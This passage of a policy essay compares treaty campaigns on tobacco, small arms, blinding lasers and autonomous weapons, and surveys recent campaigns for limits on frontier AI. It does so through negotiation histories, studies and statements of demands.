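Germany had kept the European Union from supporting an effective ban. In February 2003, about a hundred activists rallied outside the chancellor's office in Berlin and pointed out that the draft already allowed for national constitutions. By then the German government had said it would accept the chair's text, which the protesters called a skeleton of earlier versions.

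Thomas Novotny, the former chief US delegate, said publicly that the United States had taken weak positions on passive smoking, misleading labels, advertising and taxes. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Treaty Negotiations Make…*, American negotiators still opposed a total ban on terms like "light" and "low-tar" on the day the US National Cancer Institute reported that such labels deceived smokers. The final Article 11 requires members to stop packaging that gives a false impression of lower risk. It says this "may include" terms like "light", so each government decides whether to ban the word itself.

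African governments did the most to resist these changes, though they were not united at first. Campaigners from Nigeria and Zambia recall that briefings helped overcome some initial reluctance by persuading delegates that tobacco did not enrich poor countries and that the industry saw Africa as its future market. The industry lobbied African delegates too, telephoning Zambia's delegation in Geneva during the talks. In *Tobacco Control publishing workshop in South Africa*, Malone (2011), who edited the field's main journal and took no part in the negotiations, credits much of the treaty's strength to the unanimity of the African delegates.

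In the last round, every delegation except those of Germany and the United States agreed on the draft, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2003). The United States then changed its position, and on 21 May 2003 the Assembly adopted the convention unanimously. The American health secretary, Tommy Thompson, told reporters "someday I will tell you" when they asked why the American position had changed.

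Infact's report on American diplomacy had warned delegates that the United States often waters down a treaty and then fails to ratify it. The United States signed the tobacco convention in 2004 but has never ratified it, though Mackey, Liang and colleagues (2014) were still urging it to do so in *Call to Action*. The concessions were not entirely wasted, because Germany and Japan did join. The landmine negotiators at Oslo in 1997 had refused to make similar concessions, and the United States did not join their treaty either.

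### "Should" and "shall" in one text

Article 11 of the tobacco treaty, on health warnings, is more exact than its provisions on other subjects. Warnings "should" cover at least half of the main surfaces of a cigarette pack, which is a recommendation, and "shall" cover no less than 30 per cent, which is a duty. Governments that wanted large warnings got the higher figure into the text, and those that did not are bound only by the lower one.

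| Subject | Duty | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pack warnings (Article 11) | At least 30% of main surfaces, within three years | 50% or more; pictures |
| Advertising (Article 13) | Comprehensive ban within five years | Restrictions are enough where the constitution prevents a ban |
| Taxes (Article 6) | Report tax rates and consumption trends | Measures "may include" tax policies that serve health |
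| Industry influence (Article 5.3) | Protect health policy from the industry's interests | How to do it; national law sets the limits |
| Smuggling (Article 15) | Mark packs so that officials can determine their origin | "Consider" a system for tracking them |
| Liability (Article 19) | "Consider" legislation on companies' liability | Everything else |

The treaty's wording was more precise for measures that were politically easy than for those that were most useful. Paraje and colleagues (2024) note in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* that research done with the World Bank had identified higher excise taxes as the single most effective way to reduce smoking. Yet taxes got some of the softest language in the treaty because finance ministries guard them closely, whereas a government can put a warning on a pack at almost no cost.

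### Adding the details

The convention created the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all members that can adopt guidelines and negotiate protocols. Guidelines do not bind members, so the Conference is a weak version of the interpreter that Abbott and colleagues had in mind for vague rules, but it has filled some of the gaps.

Article 5.3 is a single sentence requiring governments to protect health policy from the industry. In 2008 the members adopted guidelines on how to do this. Under the guidelines, governments should deal with tobacco companies only when necessary, and openly. The guidelines also treat the companies' charitable and "socially responsible" projects as a form of marketing, according to *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a page on the industry-monitoring site Tobacco Tactics. They describe corporate social responsibility by tobacco companies as "an inherent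 contradiction".

The convention does not mention plain packs without logos, but its guidelines on packaging suggested that governments consider them. Australia introduced them in 2012. Tobacco-producing countries challenged the law at the World Trade Organization, whose panel took the guidelines into account and ruled for Australia in 2018. In that case, a health measure survived a trade challenge without a trade clause in the convention, as some advocates had expected.

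Smuggling was the first subject to get a protocol. Under a footnote to the 2003 text, negotiations on one could begin immediately after adoption, but members adopted the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products only in 2012, and it entered into force in 2018. The convention had asked members to consider tracking cigarettes, while the Protocol requires each member to ensure within five years that every pack carries a unique mark linked to information such as where and when it was made and its intended market. Governments may not delegate this task to the industry. According to WHO's regional office for Africa, the Protocol also calls for licensing and closer cooperation between police and customs services.

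The loose clause became an exact one after fifteen years, but most members are still not bound by it, because a protocol is a separate treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. At the end of 2025 the convention had 183 members and the Protocol had 71, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability* (2025).

### The 2025 conference

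The most recent Conference of the Parties met in Geneva in November 2025. Delegates from 160 members adopted non-binding decisions on the environment, funding and legal liability. A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters failed, as Sassmannshausen (2025) reported in *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*. The decision on measures that go beyond the treaty only invited members to note an expert report and consider its suggestions, according to ASH's *COP11 Synopsis* (2025).

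The hardest argument was over e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products. Campaigners want governments to treat them like cigarettes, because companies sell them to teenagers in sweet flavours and bright colours. The industry replies that the products help adults smoke less or quit. Each side can find support in the treaty. It defines tobacco products as those made entirely or partly from tobacco leaf, so it is debatable whether a liquid containing only nicotine counts. It also obliges members to prevent nicotine addiction, and its definition of tobacco control includes "harm reduction". Negotiators did not have to decide how these provisions fit together, because e-cigarettes were not yet on the market in most countries in 2003.

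Brazil proposed stronger action against nicotine addiction, and Saint Kitts and Nevis offered a rival text that earned it a Dirty Ashtray award. After many hours without consensus, the delegates postponed the matter until their 2027 meeting in Yerevan. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation, said that industry interference was unprecedented and called the make-up of some delegations "a bit out of control". Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues had already found in *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (2018) that measures against industry interference were among the least implemented parts of the treaty. Article 5.3, which covers such interference, had detailed guidelines, but governments that welcomed the industry's advice could ignore them.

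### Members and smokers

The convention entered into force on 27 February 2005 and easily passes the first test. Its members have 90 per cent of the world's population, the highest share of the four treaties. Eight of the ten countries that smoke the most cigarettes have joined, including China and Russia, which stayed out of all three weapons treaties. Of the other two, the United States has signed but not joined, and Indonesia has not signed. The convention has so many members partly because it demands little. China, for example, could join without closing any of its state-owned cigarette factories.

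Whether people smoke less because of the treaty is much harder to determine, and two large studies seem to contradict each other.

In a 2017 article in *The Lancet Public Health*, Shannon Gravely and colleagues counted how many of five measures each of 126 countries had adopted at the highest level between 2007 and 2014: high taxes, smoke-free public places, pack warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. They compared these counts with the change in adult smoking rates from 2005 to 2015. Each additional measure was associated with a fall of about 1.6 percentage points, or 0.9 points after adjusting for region, income and treaty membership.

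In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) asked whether cigarette consumption fell faster once the treaty existed. They gathered national figures for 1970 to 2015 from 71 countries that account for over 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a continued fall would not show that the treaty had an effect. They therefore tested in two ways whether the decline had sped up.

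- They looked for a break in the yearly change in cigarettes per adult after 2003. The estimate was a shift of 24 cigarettes in the wrong direction, but the margin of error ran from a decrease of one to an increase of 49, so it could be chance.
- They predicted what people would have smoked without the treaty from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. In 2008 actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult above the prediction, well within the margin of 364.

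Moving the starting point to 1999, when the process began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country did not significantly change the first result.

By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in poorer countries were smoking over 500 more.

Both studies can be right because Gravely and colleagues tested whether the measures reduce smoking, while Hoffman and colleagues tested whether adopting a treaty that promotes them reduced it. Effective measures do little to reduce smoking worldwide if too few governments adopt them, or if rising incomes in Asia make cigarettes affordable to more people at the same time. The studies also measured different outcomes, and the number of smokers can fall while those who remain smoke more.

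The first study may overstate the effect of strict measures, because the governments that adopt them may lead countries that were already turning against smoking. The second had no clear comparison group, because the treaty may also have influenced non-members, and Hoffman and colleagues concede that ten years may be too short a period. They suggest that companies moved their marketing to poorer countries as rich ones tightened their rules, perhaps partly because of the treaty. That is plausible, but they did not measure marketing. To explain Europe's results, they point out that the European Union required strict tobacco laws from countries that wanted to join. The fastest progress may therefore have come from precise rules tied to a large reward. In 2022 the same research group extended the question to treaties in general.

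Later studies are more favorable to the treaty. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, found that countries that had been members longer were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings. Huber and Arendt-Manning note that no country had pictorial warnings in 2000, so the treaty seems to have helped spread them even though it only permits them. Tax policy, where the treaty is weakest, depended on what a country had been doing before it joined. Paraje and colleagues compared smoking before and after ratification in some 170 countries and attribute reductions to ratification itself. This conflicts with Hoffman's result, and the disagreement is unresolved.

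Recent figures also complicate the view that Europe benefited while poorer regions fell behind. WHO wanted the share of people who smoke to fall by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2025. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe*, a study from September 2025, reports that only Africa and South-East Asia were on course to achieve this. It forecasts a fall of 17 per cent for Europe.

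The duty to ban tobacco advertising is the easiest to check, because the deadline in Article 13 passed long ago for nearly every member. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO FCTC 2026* (2026) counts at least 68 countries with comprehensive bans, equivalent to a little over a third of the treaty's membership. Constitutional obstacles to a ban can hardly explain why all the others lack one.

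## Campaigns on small arms, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

The campaigns on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and tobacco all ended in treaties, so comparing only those four cannot establish whether breadth or precision separates success from failure. Three other campaigns provide a better test. The campaign on small arms had hundreds of member groups but no single demand, and its first big conference produced no treaty. A small group won a binding ban on blinding lasers under a rule requiring consensus. The campaign against autonomous weapons followed the landmine model and, after thirteen years, has not won an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

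### Small arms: hundreds of groups and no common demand

Small arms are weapons that one person can carry and use, such as rifles and pistols. They were used for much of the killing in the civil wars of the 1990s. Groups that had watched the landmine treaty succeed wanted something similar, and in May 1999 they launched the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA) in The Hague.

Within IANSA, gun-control groups wanted stricter licensing of private owners, human rights groups wanted to stop exports to abusive governments, and development agencies wanted to collect leftover rifles after civil wars. Each aim needed a different law, often from a different ministry. IANSA could not unite its members by calling for a total ban, because police forces and armies need guns and many countries allow private citizens to own them.

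The network's main chance came in July 2001, at a UN conference in New York on the illicit trade in small arms. On the opening day John Bolton of the US State Department said his government would not accept limits on lawful manufacture and trade, a ban on private ownership, or a ban on supplying groups other than governments. The conference worked by consensus. African states held out for the ban on supplying armed groups until the last night and then gave way. Camilo Reyes, the Colombian diplomat who presided, publicly regretted that the concerns of one state had kept out both that ban and any language on private ownership.

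The resulting Programme of Action is a political commitment with no legal force. Governments promised to outlaw illicit manufacture, mark weapons, keep records and destroy surplus stocks. The text does not define small arms, and reporting is voluntary.

Organised opposition explains IANSA's difficulties at least as well as its lack of a single demand does. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, gained official standing at the UN in the 1990s. In 1997 it joined shooting associations and manufacturers from several countries in founding a federation to defend lawful gun ownership. Landmine campaigners faced no comparable group of owners. The gun groups also benefited from a simple message. In Brazil's 2005 referendum on banning gun sales to civilians, early polls favoured the ban, but about 64 per cent of voters rejected it after a campaign that drew on the American lobby's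 advice.

Opposition explains why the United States blocked the proposals on private ownership and armed groups. Their supporters accepted that result because they had no common text that willing governments could have adopted without the United States. Landmine campaigners had responded to a similar block by moving negotiations to another forum. Governments could accept binding rules on guns when the subject was confined to crime. Weeks before the conference, the General Assembly had adopted a binding protocol on the illegal manufacture and trafficking of firearms, which diplomats had negotiated as part of a convention on organised crime.

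### The narrower demand behind the Arms Trade Treaty

In 2003 IANSA joined Amnesty International and Oxfam in a new campaign, Control Arms, which asked for a treaty obliging governments to refuse arms exports likely to be used for atrocities. The demand covered more weapons than the 2001 conference had, including tanks and warships, but it dealt only with transfers between countries and no longer with private ownership.

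Britain sponsored the idea of an Arms Trade Treaty, much as Canada had sponsored the landmine ban. In December 2006 the General Assembly voted to begin work on the treaty, with only the United States against. The Obama administration reversed the American position in 2009 but insisted that the negotiations work by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria used that rule to block the finished text. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014.

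The Arms Trade Treaty forbids members to authorise a transfer if they know that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases the exporting government must assess the danger itself and refuse if it finds an "overriding" risk of serious harm, a term the treaty does not define. Britain and France, both members, went on supplying Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen. The preamble recognises lawful ownership for sport and recreation, but that did not satisfy the American gun lobby. The United States signed in 2013, and in 2019 President Trump told the National Rifle Association's annual meeting that he was withdrawing the signature. China joined in 2020, while Russia has never signed.

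The second attempt therefore passed the first test, a binding text in force, though its coverage is incomplete and its effect on exports uncertain. Narrowing the demand gave Britain a definite proposal to sponsor and the General Assembly a text to vote on. But the change of government in Washington and the move to majority voting also mattered. Without majority voting, three states could have blocked the treaty, however well campaigners had framed it.

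### Blinding lasers: a few experts and an exact text

A laser can destroy a person's retina silently and from a great distance. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure range and guide bombs, and several were working on lasers to disable tank sensors, which could also blind crew members looking through them. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of a ban at an international Red Cross conference in 1986.

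The International Committee of the Red Cross convened four meetings of experts on laser weapons between 1989 and 1991. Doctors, psychologists, engineers and lawyers explained that blindness caused by lasers was irreversible, that no prosthesis could replace sight, and that armies would have to care for large numbers of blinded veterans. The Red Cross set out to persuade governments and did little public campaigning. Human Rights Watch drew wider attention to the issue and a few other groups declared support, but the coalition was tiny compared with the landmine campaign.

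The United States opposed a ban at first, but in September 1995 it adopted its own policy against lasers designed to blind permanently, and then supported a treaty along the same lines. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device caused it. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind, and their version prevailed in a closed meeting. In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted that version by consensus as Protocol IV, at the review conference that deadlocked on mines.

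The prohibition depends on a few phrases:

- **"Specifically designed"** makes the test the weapon's design. A laser that happens to blind someone is not covered.
- **"As their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions"** prevents a government from defending a blinding laser by pointing to its other uses. The word "primarily" in the CCW's 1996 definition of mines left that defence open.
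- **"Permanent blindness"** means an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that is seriously disabling. The protocol sets the limit at vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes, which means being unable to make out at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200.
- **"Unenhanced vision"** means the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. A laser designed to blind people who are looking through binoculars or a gunsight falls outside the ban.

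The protocol also exempts blinding that is a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Armies could therefore keep laser rangefinders, target designators, and lasers that destroy sensors or temporarily dazzle people. The protocol requires precautions against accidental blinding, including training. It bans members from using or transferring blinding lasers, but not from developing, making or stockpiling them.

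The protocol banning blinding lasers entered into force in 1998. It has more than a hundred members, including Britain, China, France, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. No other ban in this field has a comparable membership. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in 1995, and China reportedly stopped making one that it had been offering for sale.

The case shows that a consensus forum can produce a ban without a broad coalition behind it. But it was an easy case, because no major army yet depended on blinding lasers and the exact wording assured the major powers that they could keep the lasers they did use. That assurance mattered more to them than a much larger coalition would have. When the same governments turned to mines, which they held by the million, they would accept only restrictions.

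### How the demand on autonomous weapons changed

The campaign against autonomous weapons began in London on 23 April 2013, when a human-shaped robot crossed Parliament Square handing out stickers. *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) describes autonomous weapons as an unpromising subject for a campaign because there were no victims yet, the technology was hard to explain in one line, and no government was willing to sponsor a ban. Some respected people in the humanitarian field also thought that robots might harm fewer civilians than soldiers do.

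Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain the launch of the autonomous weapons campaign through the careers of the campaigners. The same few professionals moved from one disarmament campaign to the next and took their contacts and methods with them. A new campaign tended to start when an old one freed up staff and money, or when groups were competing to be first on an issue. The shared staff and methods help explain why the autonomous weapons campaign looked so much like the campaign against landmines. They do not show that the issue was a bad choice, since a campaign to prevent a weapon has to start before there are victims.

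The coalition now called Stop Killer Robots had 160 member organisations in 66 countries by 2020. It first demanded a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Article 36, the British group that had helped to turn the nuclear campaign toward a simple ban, supplied the phrase "meaningful human control", meaning that people must keep real control over each use of force. Many governments could agree with it, partly because it left open how much control is meaningful. For example, the phrase alone does not settle whether an officer has enough control when approving a computer's list of targets at one every few seconds, or whether a commander does when sending drones to attack any tank they find in a certain valley during the next hour.

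A total ban was also hard to state exactly, because some weapons that few governments would give up already had autonomous functions. Since about 1980 warships have carried guns that can detect and fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. In 2019 the campaign published the outline of a treaty that combined a general duty to keep human control with prohibitions on certain systems. In 2021 the Red Cross made a similar proposal to ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons that target people, and to limit the rest, for example by restricting their targets or the area and time in which they operate.

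Most campaigners now ask for this mix of bans and regulations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Human Rights Watch called in 2025 for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. The ban on targeting people is the most precise part of this demand, because an engineer could check whether a system's software looks for human beings. Meaningful human control still needs a definition.

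### The landmine model and the wrong kind of issue

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, argued in 2020 that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied the landmine model for an issue it did not suit. Sauer is sympathetic to the campaign and belongs to a committee of scholars that helped start the movement against these weapons. He and Rosert found that the campaign recruited allies and informed governments in much the same way as those on landmines and blinding lasers. They criticised what it said about the weapon and the kind of treaty and forum it wanted.

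Their main point is that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. This matters because a campaign has to be able to identify a weapon to stigmatise it. Landmines come in many designs, but a deminer can recognise one. Almost any weapon can have an autonomous mode, which its crew may switch on for one task and off for the next. From the outside, the weapon may look the same as a remote-controlled one. Autonomy also causes no distinctive injury like the loss of limbs or sight that supported the earlier bans.

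Rosert and Sauer also criticised the campaign's arguments. The phrase "killer robots" attracted the press, but it made the problem sound like science fiction, which let governments call the talks premature. The argument that the weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers had worked in the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, but better software could make it untrue of autonomous weapons. The argument that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity would hold even if machines became more accurate than soldiers.

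They recommended that the campaign rely more on dignity and ask for a positive duty of human control instead of treating autonomous weapons as a category to ban. They also wanted it to press the CCW to take decisions by majority, which they read the convention as allowing, before trying to leave it. Only about thirty states then supported a ban, and the governments that had led earlier treaty processes, such as Canada and Norway, were fairly quiet.

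Campaigners can reasonably reply that the 2019 outline already included a positive duty, as Rosert and Sauer acknowledged. The number of supporting states has since more than tripled, which suggests the strategy was not badly wrong. The weapons also no longer sound futuristic. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Changing the CCW's consensus rule would also have been difficult, because the states that benefit from it would have resisted a vote on it. At the 2026 review conference, Russia blocked even the agenda on the opening day.

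The objection that autonomy is a function has held up better. States spent years on a definition and agreed on one only in September 2026, by loosening it.

### A definition that everyone could accept

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary code. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this was a long-winded way to keep gathering ideas, with ten days of meetings a year.

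ThePrint reported in March 2026 that "context appropriate human judgment and control" had replaced "meaningful human control" in the experts' draft. The word "judgment" makes the phrase easier to accept for a government that does not want to promise control at every step, and "context appropriate" lets the requirement vary with the situation.

The group finished on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, examines the definition the group adopted. Under that definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target and cause death, without intervention by a human operator.

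Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the earlier wording, but it might be under "operating together". In a network where any of several sensors may find the target and any of several launchers may fire, nobody could be sure in advance which combination of devices made up the weapon. The Dutch ambassador who chaired the group told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and merely avoided terms that they might understand differently, but Sari doubts that the two are equivalent.

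The definition also applies only to systems that kill. Read literally, it leaves out one built only to wound people or destroy equipment.

Campaigners accepted this text as a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that it did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The cluster munition campaign had started from a much looser phrase, but it had a negotiation in which to tighten the wording, which the autonomous weapons campaign did not.

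### How many states wanted a treaty

Supporters of a treaty cite several large numbers, each for a different proposal. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, on 1 December 2025. It urged the CCW's members to complete the experts' work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A government that didn't want a treaty soon, or at all, could still vote for that.

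| What states supported | Date | States |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiation" | December 2025 | 164 |
| Moving "to negotiations on an instrument" | October 2026 | 163 |
| A binding instrument, on the campaign's worldwide list | November 2026 | 130 |
| A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, during the review conference | November 2026 | 98 |
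| Negotiating from the experts' text | August 2026 | Over 70 |
| Finishing the negotiations in one year | November 2026 | About 12 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128, and because the campaign itself made three of the counts. Even so, support falls as the proposal becomes more specific. The campaign had broad support, but much of it depended on wording that did not specify whether the treaty would be legally binding.

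Opposition became firmer over the same period. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Israel and the United States joined those three countries in voting no in October 2026.

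### The review conference of November 2026

Before the CCW's review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions and referred instead to the experts' elements. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol.

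The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. In its working paper of 4 November, which Edwards summarises, it argued that existing law already applies to these weapons, that voluntary rules are quicker to update, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

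The majority's proposal lost the word "negotiate" during the week and was weakened in other ways. Løvold reports that by Thursday the draft included a sentence under which a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room could explain. Jurist reported that the Red Cross afterwards said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

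The conference adopted a mandate without a specified outcome, although Stop Killer Robots had called such a mandate a waste of resources. Russia and the United States can each block a binding text again when the experts finish their work in 2028.

### The consensus rule or the vague demand

The consensus rule was the immediate cause of the stall. Under majority voting, the 98 states that backed or were open to a binding text could have opened negotiations in November. Russia objected to negotiating at all, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations, so a more exact definition would not have met its objection.

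The consensus rule did not stop the ban on blinding lasers, so it cannot fully explain the failure to agree on autonomous weapons. A veto matters only when a state wants to use it, and the states that did so in 2026 are investing heavily in autonomous weapons while drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine. The protocol on lasers succeeded because its exact wording protected what the major powers wanted to keep, but those powers want to keep much of what campaigners want to limit in autonomous weapons. The demand to ban landmines was just as exact, and the same forum refused it in 1996.

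The vagueness of the demand did more damage earlier. It gave opponents a respectable reason to keep discussing definitions for a decade, and it made a total ban look poorly thought out because it would cover weapons that most navies regard as harmless to civilians. The American argument that autonomy is not inherently indiscriminate is strong against a total ban but much weaker against a ban on systems that target people. Opponents would have found the campaign harder to answer if it had concentrated on those systems sooner. That focus would probably have won over hesitant governments, but not Russia.

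If willing states negotiated outside the CCW, as several campaigners now want, they would have to write the definition themselves, and the looseness of the text would matter again. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven states behind the October proposal, also helped to steer the cluster munition treaty, where they turned a loose phrase into an exact exclusion clause in fifteen months. But in Dublin they negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, which had cluster munitions and knew how they worked. A negotiation on autonomous weapons would need some governments with comparable arsenals to take part, and those with the largest have said they prefer voluntary rules.

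## How wide the campaigns for limits on AI are, and whether width helps

Stop Killer Robots wants rules for one military use of AI. Other campaigns want limits on the most capable AI systems, whoever builds them. These campaigners mainly fear that people will lose control of such systems and that everyone could die as a result, which they call extinction risk. Many of their allies care more about jobs, children or the power of a few companies.

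These campaigns have grown quickly. In August 2023, a British petition from one early group had 38 signatures (Harris, 2023, *Corporate campaigns work*). By late 2026, more than 71,000 people had signed a single statement on the subject.

### Who signs, and what they sign

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has supporters from the widest range of countries. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted more than 200 signatories at the launch. Over 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations now support the call, including former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, OpenAI's chief scientist, the Beijing Academy of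 Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. No other campaign described here has comparable Chinese support.

The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers expect a binding treaty to follow, and they cite the landmine and nuclear ban treaties as proof that middle powers and campaigners can make one without the strongest states. They offer ten examples of red lines, from AI control of nuclear launches to systems that copy themselves without permission, but they endorse none in particular and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. One example is a ban on weapons that kill without "meaningful human control", a phrase that government experts on autonomous weapons dropped in 2026. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the call asked for.

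The organisers report that the same six subjects, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, came up at each of their six workshops. They see this as a sign of convergence, but it is weak evidence because the campaign convened the workshops, and people who agree that a subject needs a red line may still disagree about where to draw it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from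 a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They range from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and include Prince Harry, according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

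The statement does not mention a treaty. Anthony Aguirre of the institute said the aim was to broaden the debate and seek international cooperation, perhaps modelled on treaties about nuclear weapons or biological research, People Matters reported. The text was short but left room for different readings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

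The Future of Life Institute then convened a wider alliance in New Orleans in January 2026, which produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The forty-two organisations that endorse it on its website include groups that rarely appear on the same list, such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

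The declaration's 33 principles, grouped under five headings, cover AI monopolies, chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children, legal personhood for AI, and the liability of company executives. One principle repeats the October demand almost word for word, but the condition is now that scientists agree superintelligence "can" be developed safely, instead of "will". This is weaker, since experts could agree that a safe method exists without trusting any company to use it. Endorsers agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, none of which calls for a treaty.

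A fourth group, mainly from human rights and digital rights, called on 29 September 2026 for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. It included more than 60 civil society organisations and experts, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In its statement, reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the group asks governments to begin negotiating a binding international agreement and investors to stop financing frontier models.

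The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- independent certification of models before release;
- disclosure of safety spending and serious incidents;
- human rights and environmental checks throughout the supply chain;
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control;
- strict limits in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Taken literally, a model that inspectors had certified as safe would still be illegal until companies had also met their environmental duties.

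ControlAI, based in Britain, focuses mostly on legislators. The British version of its *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The Canadian version goes further and calls for Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence.

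PauseAI, a volunteer protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and control them democratically. It favours an international treaty to enforce the halt.

| Campaign | What it would stop | Until when | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call | Uses and behaviours still to be chosen | Permanently | Yes |
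| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not mentioned |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Developing superintelligence, along with many other practices | Scientific consensus and public support, for superintelligence | Not mentioned |
| Frontier AI moratorium | Developing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Five conditions | Yes |
| ControlAI | In Britain, nothing named; in Canada, developing superintelligence | No end date | In the Canadian wording |
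| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general systems | Safe methods and democratic control | Yes |

Other groups have different demands. In July 2026 more than 50 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International, proposed ten measures to protect children from AI, Save the Children reported. A letter covered by Fortune (2026) the same month called for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once.

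### One alliance or one issue

Supporters of a wide alliance argue that the dangers have the same source. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, wrote that people should distrust AI executives but believe them when they call their technology dangerous. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for regulation that holds companies accountable for past harm and prevents future harm. The moratorium's signatories make the same connection, listing fraud, surveillance, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth alongside the threat to human existence.

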